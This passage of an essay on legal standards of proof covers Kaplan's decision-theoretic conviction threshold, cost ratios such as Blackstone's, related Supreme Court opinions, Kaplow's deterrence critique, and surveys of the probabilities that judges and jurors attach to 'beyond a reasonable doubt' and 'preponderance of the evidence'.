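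The unit of cost makes no difference, because the threshold depends only on the cost ratio, *Di* divided by *Dg*. The jury should convict when the odds of guilt exceed this ratio. The best-known ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Jellema also mentions Voltaire, who thought it wiser to acquit two guilty people than to condemn one innocent person, and Benjamin Franklin, who raised the number of guilty people to a hundred.

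| Cost ratio | Threshold | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | |
| 2 | 0.667 | Voltaire |
| 3 | 0.75 | |
| 9 | 0.9 | |
| 10 | 0.909 | Blackstone |
| 100 | 0.990 | Franklin |

In a civil case, the two costs are the cost of wrongly ordering a defendant to pay and the cost of wrongly refusing a plaintiff compensation. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5, close to Eggleston's 51 per cent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a set of course notes from 2012, suggests why the costs might be closer to equal in a civil case than in a criminal one. After an accident somebody has to bear the loss, and a court that refuses compensation leaves it with the plaintiff. But a criminal court that acquits for lack of evidence doesn't punish anyone else by doing so.

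In 1972 England's Criminal Law Revision Committee wrote that convicting a guilty person is "as much in the public interest" as acquitting an innocent one. Ligertwood points out that if wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions are therefore equally bad, the formula lowers the criminal threshold to 0.5. Courts would then convict anyone slightly more likely guilty than not, which the committee can hardly have wanted.

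Kaplan did not conclude that judges should give jurors a number. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he gave two reasons why judges don't tell jurors to convict when *P* exceeds 0.995. One was that in a rational system the costs would "vary with the crime for which the defendant is being tried", and even with the defendant, so no single number would suit every trial. The other was that this instruction would be like telling jurors to convict one innocent person in every 200. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe later made a moral objection to stating such a rate.

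### Cullison and the value of correct verdicts

Kaplan's formula includes only mistakes, but two of a trial's four possible outcomes are correct verdicts. Alan Cullison independently reached a similar analysis and published it in the *University of Toledo Law Review* in 1969. According to DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, Cullison used the difference between convicting and acquitting an innocent person, and the difference between acquitting and convicting a guilty person. Jellema credits Tribe with the formula that covers all four outcomes, but Cullison's differences already include them.

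To derive the fuller formula, give each outcome a value, and let *AI* be the value of acquitting an innocent person, *CI* that of convicting an innocent person, *CG* that of convicting a guilty person and *AG* that of acquitting a guilty person. The jury should convict if the expected value of a conviction is higher than that of an acquittal:

*P* × *CG* + (1 − *P*) × *CI* > *P* × *AG* + (1 − *P*) × *AI*

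Collecting the terms for guilt on one side and those for innocence on the other gives

*P* > (*AI* − *CI*) / [(*AI* − *CI*) + (*CG* − *AG*)]

This has the same form as Kaplan's threshold, except that *Di* is now the difference between a correct acquittal and a wrongful conviction, and *Dg* is the difference between a correct conviction and a wrongful acquittal.

The values assigned to correct verdicts can change the threshold substantially. In the table below, a wrongful conviction is always worth −10 and a wrongful acquittal −1, as in a simple reading of Blackstone. The second row uses values that the law professor Erik Lillquist proposed in 2002, and the last three rows use invented values.

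| What the values emphasise | Innocent acquitted | Guilty convicted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes only | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Some credit for convicting the guilty (Lillquist) | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Much more credit for convicting the guilty | 0 | 7 | 0.56 |
| Much more credit for acquitting the innocent | 9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The most credit for convicting the guilty | 0 | 11 | 0.45 |

In 2009, as Jellema reports, the philosopher Larry Laudan and his co-author Harry Saunders found the same spread when they compared proposals that all made a wrongful conviction ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal. The resulting thresholds ran from 0.55 to 0.95. They argued that some plausible values would put the threshold below 0.5, so that a jury should convict some people who are probably innocent.

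The trouble arises partly because "ten times worse" has no fixed meaning on a scale without a natural zero. DeKay compares such scales to temperature. The reading on a 20°C day is twice the reading on a 10°C day in Celsius, but not in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 68 and 50. If you subtract 10 from all four of Lillquist's values, a wrongful conviction is worth −20 and a wrongful acquittal −11, which makes the first less than twice as bad as the second. The threshold is still 0.83, because subtracting the same amount from every value leaves the differences unchanged.

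The natural solution is to measure each mistake against the verdict the court should have given. Blackstone's principle then means that the loss from convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting him is at least ten times the loss from acquitting a guilty person instead of convicting him. On that reading, Kaplan's short formula is correct, and the fuller formula is a warning about how to choose the two losses.

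Günther (2026) defends the short formula on moral grounds in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He argues that a court should aim only to give people the punishment they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. A correct conviction and a correct acquittal both treat the defendant as he deserves, so both have a cost of zero. The argument works only because Günther excludes the benefits of deterring crime and of keeping dangerous people in prison. Someone who thinks these are among the main reasons to have criminal courts will value a correct conviction differently from a correct acquittal.

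Tribe objected that the costs may themselves depend on *P*, since people might mind a wrongful conviction more if the evidence had been weak. He thought that there might then be two thresholds, with the jury convicting between them and acquitting on either side, or the reverse. DeKay shows that this can't happen if each cost is a linear function of *P*. The advantage of convicting is then a quadratic function of *P*, negative when *P* is 0 and positive when *P* is 1. Because the graph of a quadratic turns only once, it can cross zero only once in between.

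### The Supreme Court's comparison of costs

Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court had compared the harms of different mistakes before Kaplan proposed a formula for doing so. McCauliff quotes *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), in which the Court said that litigation always has a "margin of error". When one party has "an interest of transcending value" at stake, such as a criminal defendant's liberty, the law reduces that margin for that party by requiring the other side to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

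Harlan cited Kaplan in his *Winship* opinion, twelve years after *Speiser*, and used similar language. He wrote that the choice of a standard should reflect "the comparative social disutility" of the two kinds of mistake, and that the criminal standard rests on society's judgement that it is "far worse" to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. DeKay quotes Richard Bell, who later called Kaplan's article the intellectual origin of the Court's whole doctrine on standards of proof. That is an exaggeration, since *Speiser* came before the article, but Kaplan clearly influenced Harlan.

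In *Addington*, the Court arranged the three standards by how they divide the risk of a mistake. The parties to a private dispute over money share the risk about equally, since society has only a "minimal concern with the outcome". In a criminal trial, society takes on "almost the entire risk of error". The Court placed indefinite confinement in a mental hospital between these two. In Kaplan's terms, the cost ratio is about 1 in the private dispute and far higher in the criminal trial.

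The *Santosky* majority's comparison of the two mistakes about parental rights likewise implies a cost ratio greater than 1. If the threshold for clear and convincing evidence is 0.75 to 0.8, the ratio would be between 3 and 4. The majority also held that a standard must be "calibrated in advance" for a whole class of cases, so that everyone knows at the start how the law divides the risk of error. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, wanted more attention to the particulars of individual cases.

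None of these opinions gives a figure, but the Court came close in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), where it called a cost ratio of 10, which two scholars had assumed in a model, "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption". According to DeKay, the scholars had taken the number from Blackstone, which the Court didn't mention. A year earlier, in *Patterson v. New York*, the Court had written that the risk society must bear to protect the innocent is "not without limits". This implies that the cost ratio is finite, because an infinite ratio would require a probability of guilt of 1, so courts could never convict anyone.

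### Why a cost ratio isn't a ratio of mistakes

DeKay argues that the same threshold for conviction can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, including one with more wrongful convictions. Many writers have misread Blackstone's principle as a forecast, assuming that if juries convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 0.91, ten guilty people will go free for every innocent person convicted.

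Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and 1,000 defendants come to trial. For 900 of them the probability of guilt is 0.95, and for the other 100 it is 0.6. The courts convict the 900 and acquit the 100. If the probabilities are accurate, about 45 of those convicted are innocent and about 60 of those acquitted are guilty. That is about three wrongful convictions for every four wrongful acquittals, far more than one for every nine. In the next table, the 900 strong cases stay the same and the weak ones change.

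| Weak cases | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.1 | 45 | 10 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 100 at 0.6 | 45 | 60 | 3 to 4 |
| 675 at 0.6 | 45 | 405 | 1 to 9 |

The mistaken belief understandably comes from reading percentages of two different groups as a ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that with a threshold of 0.9, we should expect at most 10 per cent of convictions and at most 90 per cent of acquittals to be wrong. These figures don't imply a ratio of 10 to 90 between wrong convictions and wrong acquittals, because the number of people convicted can differ greatly from the number acquitted. Both figures are also upper limits, which the courts would reach only if every defendant's probability of guilt were right at the threshold.

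The real ratio of mistakes depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. Jellema adds Laudan's point that American courts have many rules that favour the defendant, such as those that keep evidence from the jury, and that these lead to more wrongful acquittals whatever the threshold.

McCauliff, who also surveyed federal judges about the standards, confuses the two ratios. She writes that if proof beyond a reasonable doubt means 95 per cent, society prefers twenty guilty people to go free before one innocent person is convicted, and that at 99 per cent the number is one hundred. These numbers don't follow from the percentages if they count people the courts actually free. They are slightly wrong even as cost ratios, since 0.95 corresponds to 19 and 0.99 to 99. She probably got twenty because 5 per cent is one in twenty, but one in twenty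 is the share of convictions at the threshold that are wrong.

DeKay says that Tribe and the *Harvard Law Review* both attributed a similar mistake to Harlan, taking his aim to be that wrongful acquittals should outnumber wrongful convictions. Harlan had argued only that a lower criminal standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, which is true whatever the mix of guilty and innocent defendants.

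DeKay thinks the fault lies in wanting a particular ratio of mistakes at all. The example of the 1,000 defendants supports him. The courts could get one wrongful conviction for every nine wrongful acquittals by picking 246 of the 900 strong cases at random and acquitting those defendants too. This would spare about 12 innocent people and free about 234 guilty ones, or 19 guilty people for each innocent person spared. But with a cost ratio of 9, sparing one innocent person justifies freeing at most nine guilty ones, so the verdicts would be worse overall even though the courts had the ratio they wanted.

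A different aim would be to make as few mistakes as possible of either kind, and a threshold of 0.5 does this. Convicting a defendant is a mistake with probability 1 − *P*, and acquitting him is a mistake with probability *P*, so convicting is less likely to be a mistake than acquitting when *P* is above 0.5, and more likely when it is below. Because this threshold minimizes the chance of a mistake for each defendant, it also minimizes the expected total, whatever mixture of defendants comes to court.

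In the original example, all 1,000 defendants are convicted at a threshold of 0.5, which results in 85 wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. A threshold of 0.9 results in 105 mistakes in total. But if each wrongful conviction counts as 9 units of harm and each wrongful acquittal as 1, the 85 mistakes add up to 765 units and the 105 mistakes to only 465. A society that sets a high criminal standard therefore accepts more mistakes in exchange for less harmful ones.

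### Who chooses the costs

Kaplan thought the harm done by a wrong verdict varied with the defendant. If jurors estimated that harm themselves, the results could be alarming. Ligertwood imagines a man on trial for burglary after a series of break-ins. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. He is unemployed, with a bad reputation and no family to support, so a jury might think a wrongful conviction would matter little. If the jury decided that a wrongful acquittal was twice as bad as a wrongful conviction, the threshold would be 1/3, and it would convict him even though he was probably innocent.

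In more extreme cases, there is no useful threshold. If jurors think the public would be better off with a disliked man in prison even if he is innocent, *Di* is negative, and they should convict him whatever the evidence. If they think the penalty is too harsh even for a guilty person, *Dg* is negative, and they should always acquit. According to DeKay, Kaplan recognised the first possibility.

Ligertwood replies that the law has never allowed juries to convict on this basis. Jurors do sometimes acquit a guilty person out of sympathy, for instance because he would lose his job, and the prosecution can't appeal. But a defendant can appeal against a conviction that the evidence doesn't support. Ligertwood also notes that if jurors were meant to weigh the consequences, they would be told about the defendant's character and likely sentence, which they generally aren't.

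According to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaplan approved of hiding a defendant's criminal record from jurors, in case it led them to convict an innocent person. But he thought they should know if a conviction carried a mandatory minimum sentence, because this was plainly relevant to the costs of a wrong verdict. The notes describe these positions as inconsistent, since a criminal record also affects the costs. Kaplan could answer that jurors are likely to overreact to a criminal record but not to a sentence, though this is a claim about how jurors behave and cannot be derived from his formula.

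Lawmakers or appeal courts could avoid most of these difficulties by setting the costs in advance for each type of case, as *Santosky* requires. Tribe thought that if anyone used the formula it should be a lawmaker, and DeKay agrees. The unemployed burglary suspect would then face the same standard as a banker with four children. But the threshold would fit some cases badly, because a legislature must choose one cost ratio for defendants whose lives a conviction would affect very differently.

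Ligertwood thinks the formula could help Australian judges choose the standard in civil cases. It explains why a bare balance of probabilities is enough in a suit over a road accident, because a mistake in either direction costs about the same if both drivers are insured. But the best explanation of the standard in these cases then depends on insurance, which judges are officially supposed to ignore.

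### Whether graver crimes need a higher threshold

Under Kaplan's formula, a more serious charge doesn't always require a higher threshold. Decades in prison are much worse than a fine, so a wrongful conviction for murder is worse than one for shoplifting, but acquitting a murderer is also worse than acquitting a shoplifter. Suppose that for shoplifting a wrongful conviction has a cost of 10 and a wrongful acquittal has a cost of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.91. If both costs are 20 times as high for murder, at 200 and 20, the threshold remains 0.91. If the cost of a wrongful acquittal for murder is instead 40, because the murderer may kill again, the threshold drops to 0.83. If it is only 5, the threshold rises to 0.98. Whether the threshold rises or falls depends on which cost increases by the larger factor, and the formula can't determine which one does.

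Günther argues that the threshold should rise with the severity of the punishment. In his account, the cost of a wrongful conviction grows with that severity, while the cost of a wrongful acquittal stays fixed because an acquitted person receives no punishment. If a wrongful conviction is *s* times as costly as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is *s* / (*s* + 1). To illustrate, he counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. Dutch law allows 30 years for murder, so *s* is 10 and the threshold is about 0.91. Shoplifting carries up to four years and a fine, which he converts to an *s* of about 1.35 and a threshold of about 0.57.

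Günther's illustration doesn't fit his theory. He says that *s* is never below 1 and that his threshold is therefore always above 0.5. But on this scale, a crime with a maximum sentence of one year would have an *s* of 1/3 and a threshold of 0.25. He could repair the scale by adding 1 to every value of *s*, which would give thresholds of about 0.92 for murder and 0.70 for shoplifting. He presents the figures only as a proof of concept, but raising the shoplifting threshold from 0.57 to 0.70 would change the verdict in many cases.

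Günther's assumption that all wrongful acquittals are equally bad is harder to fix. He bases his account on the idea that worse crimes deserve worse punishments. If so, a murderer who escapes punishment would seem to be further from what he deserves than a shoplifter who does. If wrongful acquittals are also worse for more serious crimes, the argument for a higher threshold is much weaker.

Günther also derives the probability of guilt that a judge should assign before hearing any evidence. To presume innocence, he sets it at 1 minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the judge begins at 0.1, or odds of 1:9, and the evidence must multiply those odds by 81 to reach 9:1. The harm of a wrongful conviction therefore counts twice, in the threshold and in the starting point. If 0.1 is lower than the actual evidence-free probability of guilt, the judge's final probability will also be too low,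 and the verdict will no longer be the one with the lowest expected harm.

Some decisions call for a threshold far below 0.5. Jellema discusses detaining people whom a court thinks likely to commit a violent crime. The psychologist John Monahan suggested in 1977 that it might be better to commit ten harmless people to a hospital for three days than to leave one person free to kill during that time. This reverses Blackstone's ratio and gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09. Three days in a hospital is a small harm compared with a death, which makes such a low threshold less shocking.

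### Disagreement about the costs

Even a legislature that wanted to use the formula would need figures to put into it, and surveys suggest that people disagree about them. In one study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, cited by Jellema, the median former patient thought that one needless use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary. The median doctor thought that one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses. Kaplan's formula converts these answers into thresholds of 0.993 for the patients and 0.125 for the doctors, and neither group would accept the average.

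These surveys also asked only about mistakes and left out correct decisions. Laudan and Saunders suggested asking judges or jurors how much they would pay to turn a wrongful conviction into a correct acquittal, and how much to turn a wrongful acquittal into a correct conviction. These amounts correspond to the two differences in the fuller formula, so the method avoids the problem of the missing zero. People could still disagree, however, and how much they would pay also depends on how much money they have.

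Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus to discover, and instead recommends a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which you choose values for the outcomes, calculate the threshold, and revise the values if the threshold seems unreasonable. He tries it on an imaginary law that allows up to two years' detention for repeat violent offenders. He first treats failing to detain a dangerous person as ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 0.1. He finds this much too low for two years' detention. He then treats the failure as only slightly worse and gets about 0.5, which he accepts.

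The method makes clear where the numbers come from, but it weakens Kaplan's original claim. Kaplan offered a way to derive a threshold from costs, whereas Jellema adjusts the costs to fit a threshold that seems reasonable. The formula then works as a test of consistency. A person who says that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, measured against the correct verdicts, and also wants juries to convict at 0.99 has to give up one of these views, but the formula doesn't determine which one.

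### Kaplow on people who never reach court

Kaplan's calculation takes as given which people come before the court. The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow objects in *Burden of Proof* (2011) that the standard of proof also affects what people do long before any trial. He argues that the best standard has to balance deterrence against "chilling costs", the losses when fear of a mistaken verdict discourages lawful conduct. For example, if patients can win negligence suits on weak evidence, careless surgeons may take more care, but careful surgeons may refuse risky operations that their patients need.

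Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, accepts reasoning like Kaplan's for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear power plant. An agency should refuse the licence if the odds that the plant is dangerous exceed the loss from banning a safe plant divided by the gain from banning a dangerous one. If the gain is 100 times the loss, a probability of danger just above 1/101 is enough to justify refusal.

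For past conduct, Kaplow asks what would happen if courts required slightly weaker evidence. People would commit fewer harmful acts, but they would also give up some lawful ones. Courts should keep lowering the requirement until the losses catch up with the gains. He measures evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often harmful acts produce such evidence as lawful acts do. This is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. A court should hold the defendant liable when

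likelihood ratio > (*chilled* × *loss*) / (*deterred* × *gain*)

Here *chilled* and *deterred* measure how many lawful and harmful acts, respectively, people give up as the risk of liability increases. *Loss* is the social value lost when a lawful act is given up, and *gain* is the social value gained when a harmful one is. Suppose that a small change in the requirement would discourage 200 lawful acts worth $1,000 each and 50 harmful acts that would each do $2,000 of net damage, and that the risk of liability changes equally for the two groups. The right-hand side is then 200,000/100,000, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 2.

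The formula doesn't include the probability that the defendant did anything wrong. Suppose two defendants in different lines of business each face evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. In the first business, harmful and lawful acts are equally common before considering the evidence, so the final odds are 4:1 and the probability of wrongdoing is 0.8. In the second, lawful acts are nine times as common, so the odds are 4:9 and the probability is about 0.31. Only the first defendant loses under a preponderance standard, but both are liable under Kaplow's rule if the figures for deterrence and chilling are the same in both businesses.

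This is hard to accept as a rule for individual trials, because the second defendant must pay although he is probably blameless. Kaplow would answer that the aim is to maximise social welfare, and that the familiar standards ignore most of what affects it. He also allows that background conditions can influence both sets of quantities. Where lawful acts are much more common, a weak evidence requirement may discourage more of them, which raises the likelihood ratio he requires and could protect the second defendant. But a judge would need to know how many operations surgeons don't perform, and how many more they would refuse if the rule changed. A legislature can at least take a position on Kaplan's two costs without that information.

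Kaplow's criticism is more damaging to the idea that raising the standard always makes a finding of liability more likely to be correct. Suppose that courts require a likelihood ratio of 4 from injured patients, and that the cases reaching them involve 100 careless operations and 100 careful ones. At the borderline, the odds of carelessness are 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If the courts raise the requirement to 5, surgeons feel safer and take on more high-risk patients. Suppose the cases then involve 110 careless operations and 200 careful ones. The odds at the new borderline are 5 × 110/200, or 2.75:1, a probability of about 0.73. A surgeon who only just loses is therefore more likely to have been careful than before, even though the courts required stronger evidence.

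## The numbers judges and jurors gave, 1969 to the present

Kaplan's formula gives the threshold a court ought to use, given how harmful it considers each kind of wrong verdict. Which thresholds judges and jurors have in mind is a question of fact. Frank had complained in *Larson* that McBaine never tried his phrases on laypeople. In the late 1960s Rita Simon, a sociologist at the University of Illinois, began asking people to put numbers on these thresholds.

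### Simon's judges, jurors and students

Simon mailed 1,200 state and federal trial judges a questionnaire asking them to translate "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "by a preponderance of the evidence" into probabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. About a third replied, and she published their answers in 1969. In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), Simon and Mahan compared these answers with those of 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and 88 sociology students. The judges answered in the abstract, but the jurors and students filled in the questionnaire after listening to a recorded murder trial and deliberating in small groups.

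| Who answered | Reasonable doubt, mean | Reasonable doubt, median | Preponderance, mean | Preponderance, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 8.9 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Jurors | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Students | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

The judges' answers for reasonable doubt varied widely around the average. Of the 347 who gave a figure, 106 put it at 10, 112 at 9 or 9.5, and 108 at 8 or lower. If they decided cases as they answered, about a third of them would convict a defendant who was 85 per cent likely to be guilty, and the rest would acquit.

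The judges agreed more closely about the civil standard. More than half chose 5.5, which was the first mark above even odds because the scale was marked at every half point. They probably meant anything over 50 per cent. The mean is higher than the median because a few judges gave very high figures, including ten who put the civil standard at 10.

Simon and Mahan concluded that jurors hardly distinguish the two standards, since their mean answers were 7.7 for a preponderance and 7.9 for reasonable doubt. The medians, 7.5 and 8.6, are further apart. Eleven jurors pulled the criminal mean down by putting reasonable doubt at 5 or lower, which would mean convicting people who are no more likely to be guilty than innocent. Some of them may have misread the question. The finding that jurors set the civil standard higher than judges did is more secure, because only 10 of the 69 jurors put a preponderance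 at 5.5 or below, where most of the judges put it. But the jurors answered the civil question just after a murder trial.

The questionnaire also listed fourteen crimes. The law sets one standard for all of them, and the judges nearly kept to it, with medians of 9.2 for murder and 8.7 for petty larceny. The jurors' medians were 9.5 and 7.5, equivalent to odds of 19:1 and 3:1. The jurors' answers roughly fit what Kaplan had thought rational if the harm from a mistake varies with the crime.

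Simon and Mahan were surprised that the order of their questions seemed to affect verdicts. Half of the jurors and students gave a verdict on the recorded trial and then a probability of guilt, while the other half gave the probability first. Before deliberating, 51 per cent of the jurors who started with the verdict voted guilty, against 38 per cent of those who started with the probability. Among students the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. Simon and Mahan thought that estimating a probability makes people cautious. That may be right, but the two groups of jurors had only 37 and 32 members, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

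Simon also asked the judges whether jurors should stop giving verdicts and only estimate how likely guilt or negligence was, leaving the court to turn the estimate into a decision. More than 90 per cent preferred the existing system. They said that percentages "simply cannot encompass all the factors", and that jurors already understood the standards and applied them as judges would wish. The jurors' civil figures cast doubt on the second claim. Most jurors (62 per cent) and students (69 per cent) also wanted to keep the existing system. The plan they rejected, which resembles the one Lindley suggested in 2004, takes the verdict away from the jury, so someone could reject it and still want judges to tell jurors that a preponderance means more than 50 per cent.

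### Winter on the jurors' civil figure

Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge, thought the gap between judges and jurors might be a serious defect in the legal system. In *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* (1971), he argued that the judges had the civil standard right. Criminal courts prefer mistakes that favour the defendant, but civil courts have no good reason to favour either side. They should therefore try to be right as often as possible, which means finding for the plaintiff whenever the plaintiff's case is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. In the earlier example of 100 plaintiffs with a 60 per cent case, jurors who required 77 per cent would find against all of them, including the 60 who deserved to win.

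Lawyers tolerate some disobedience by juries. At the time, a plaintiff who had been even slightly careless in theory could not recover damages, and according to Winter, lawyers and judges expected jurors to soften this rule. But nobody had ever approved of jurors quietly raising the civil standard of proof.

He suspected that jurors knew "beyond a reasonable doubt" from the media and applied it in civil cases, as the jurors in *Larson* may have done. He also blamed the demand for "actual belief" in *Sargent*, because in his view a civil jury has to find "probabilities, not facts". His remedy, which contained no percentage, was for the judge to tell civil jurors that reasonable doubt is the standard for criminal cases, and that the defendant wins if the two sides' evidence is equally persuasive.

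Winter opposed giving criminal jurors a number. He thought a civil jury can compare the two sides without measuring either, but that an instruction about a one-in-twenty chance of innocence would require a criminal jury to measure the evidence. You can tell which of two suitcases is heavier by lifting them, but not whether one is 19 times as heavy as the other. He also doubted that "one in twenty" conveys the same degree of certainty to every juror. He would have told jurors to convict only if they believed in the defendant's guilt and would risk comparable interests of their own on a belief that strong. Each jury would then choose its own threshold. Winter accepted this because he wanted juries to express the community's view of how much risk of convicting an innocent person is tolerable, but his instruction would do nothing to narrow the spread that Simon had found.

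### Later surveys of judges

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein surveyed judges of his court, the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York, on the probabilities they attached to standards of proof. Daniel Fatico had pleaded guilty, and the government wanted a longer sentence because, it said, he belonged to organised crime. No trial had established this, so Weinstein had to choose a standard of proof for it. Of the ten judges whose figures he reported, nine gave a number for reasonable doubt, ranging from 76 to 95 per cent (odds of about 3:1 to 19:1). Four of the nine chose 85. One judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, a stricter form of the middle standard, at 90 per cent and reasonable doubt at 85, which reverses their legal order.

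Weinstein's estimate for reasonable doubt was 95 per cent or more, higher than most of his colleagues'. He thought the variation among the judges' estimates supported an argument by the medieval philosopher Maimonides. Maimonides warned that if the law lets judges punish when guilt is almost certain, some will punish when it is a little less certain, and others when it is less certain still, until they execute people on a slight probability. A very high standard allows for judges who apply a somewhat lower one. Weinstein required the government to prove Fatico's membership by clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence, though he would have preferred proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

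McCauliff modelled a much larger survey on Weinstein's. In 1981 she wrote to all active, senior and retired federal judges, and 195 completed her questionnaire. Their answers averaged 55.33 per cent for a preponderance, 74.99 for clear and convincing evidence, and 90.28 for reasonable doubt.

She asked about nine phrases, and some of the answers show how loosely judges use numbers. Lawyers define a preponderance as "more probable than not", yet the judges' average for "more probable than not" was 52.56, nearly three points below their average for a preponderance. Ten judges put "more probable than not" below 50 per cent, which contradicts its meaning. The Supreme Court treats "probable cause" and "reasonable cause" as the same standard, but the judges gave them averages of 44.52 and 40.73. A difference of three or four points between two of these averages therefore means very little.

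Twenty-one judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 100 per cent. Courts using that threshold would acquit everyone, as Weinstein had pointed out in *Fatico*. The judges' explanations suggest they meant that no reasonable doubt may remain. One wrote that proof beyond a reasonable doubt "must be 100% beyond a reasonable doubt". Another, who gave no figure, would first discard any evidence that raised only unreasonable doubts and then require all the remaining evidence to point to guilt. The rule that no reasonable doubt may remain holds on any reading of the standard, but it doesn't settle how probable guilt must be.

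Other judges told McCauliff that percentages were "unknown to the law", or that judges do not think in such terms. One said the only meaningful question was whether the fact-finders were satisfied.

A later survey produced nearly the same averages. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), an article in *Judicature*, reports answers that 124 judges gave at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. All but three sat in state trial courts. Almost everyone present took part, a far higher response rate than Simon's, but the sample included only judges who happened to attend.

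| Survey of judges | Preponderance (%) | Clear and convincing (%) | Reasonable doubt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1969 (mean) | 61 | not asked | 89 |
| *Fatico*, 1978 (range) | just over 50 to 51 | 60 to 75 | 76 to 95 |
| McCauliff, 1982 (mean) | 55.3 | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, 2016 (mean) | 54.4 | 73.4 | 90.1 |

The average for reasonable doubt changed little across the three larger surveys. A threshold of 90 per cent corresponds to a cost ratio of 9 in Kaplan's formula, close to Blackstone's 10, though some judges may have had Blackstone in mind when they answered. Individual judges still differed, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 7 percentage points in the 2016 survey. A judge one standard deviation below the mean would convict at 83 per cent, or odds of about 5:1, while one the same distance above it would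 require 97 per cent, or about 33:1.

The 2016 survey found almost no connection between a judge's figures and length of service, type of caseload, or whether the judge had been elected. Two of the 18 comparisons showed statistically significant differences, and about one would be expected by chance. The article also repeats a mistake about the earlier research, giving 7.3 as the civil figure of Simon and Mahan's jurors and students. These groups thought "a jury" would use 7.3, but their own figures were higher.

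### What a stated figure measures

A judge who answers "90 per cent" may be reporting the law as she understands it, or the level at which she would convict. The legal scholar Barbara Underwood suggested in 1977 that Simon's judges had reported the law. McCauliff objects that Underwood gave no reason for thinking so. Simon had asked the judges what probability they would require themselves, and what probability a jury and a judge would each have in mind when convicting. The three sets of answers were almost identical, but they would also be almost identical if the judges had stated the law each time.

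A verdict depends on both the threshold a person requires and the probability they assign to the case, so even an honest report of the threshold is not enough to predict it. In a footnote, Winter warned that the gap between judges' and jurors' thresholds might have no "operational effect", because the two groups might also attach different probabilities to the same evidence. For example, a judge who requires 55 per cent and puts the plaintiff's case at 60 would find for the plaintiff, and so would a juror who requires 77 per cent and puts it at 80. Winter's worry about plaintiffs is justified only if jurors require a higher probability than judges without rating the same evidence correspondingly higher, and Simon's questionnaire could not establish that.

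The ballots from the recorded murder trial provide a rough check, because the same people gave both a probability and a verdict. Among the jurors who gave the probability first, those who then voted guilty had put the likelihood of guilt at 6.8 on average, but the 69 jurors said on average that they would need 7.9 to convict. If every juror had required 7.9, the average among those voting guilty would have been at least that high. This suggests that some people convict on less than they say they need, but the evidence is weak because it involves only about 12 people and jurors with low thresholds are the most likely to convict.

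Later research with laypeople supports the same conclusion. Cicchini and White, in a study summarised by The Legal Watchdog (2018), gave mock jurors one of the three standards and left reasonable doubt undefined. Conviction rates did not differ significantly between the groups. In 1996 Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick found that 480 adults eligible for jury service put the criminal standard at 61 per cent on average. But a small survey of jurors in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996) produced averages from 79.4 to 93.9 per cent, depending on how the instruction described reasonable doubt. Lay figures vary far more between studies than judges' figures do, so no single figure represents what jurors think.

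A person's threshold may not be fixed either. Conklin, in *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting*, reports that jurors raise the standard to acquit a defendant they sympathise with and lower it to convict one they don't. Someone who answers 90 per cent on a questionnaire that describes no particular defendant may therefore apply 80 per cent to Ligertwood's unemployed burglary suspect.

These difficulties weaken a popular argument for putting a number on reasonable doubt. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, cite the surveys as evidence that fact-finders understand the phrase in "wildly heterogeneous" ways, and conclude that courts convict one defendant and acquit another on essentially the same facts. Harry Saunders, Laudan's co-author, argued in 2005 that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection therefore requires a number. Such unequal verdicts very probably happen,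 but the surveys can't show how often, because nobody knows how closely people's verdicts follow their stated figures. Familiarity with probability also may not produce agreement. Saunders trained 130 business professionals in it before asking for their thresholds, and the answers still ranged from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

### Telling mock jurors the number

Experiments avoid part of the problem by giving people a threshold instead of asking for one. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton did this with student mock jurors in 1985. When the instruction defined the standard in ordinary legal language, the students' verdicts did not depend on which of the three standards they received. When it stated the standard as 51, 71 or 91 per cent, higher figures led to more verdicts for the defendant. The figures did not have this effect when the instruction combined them with the legal definition.

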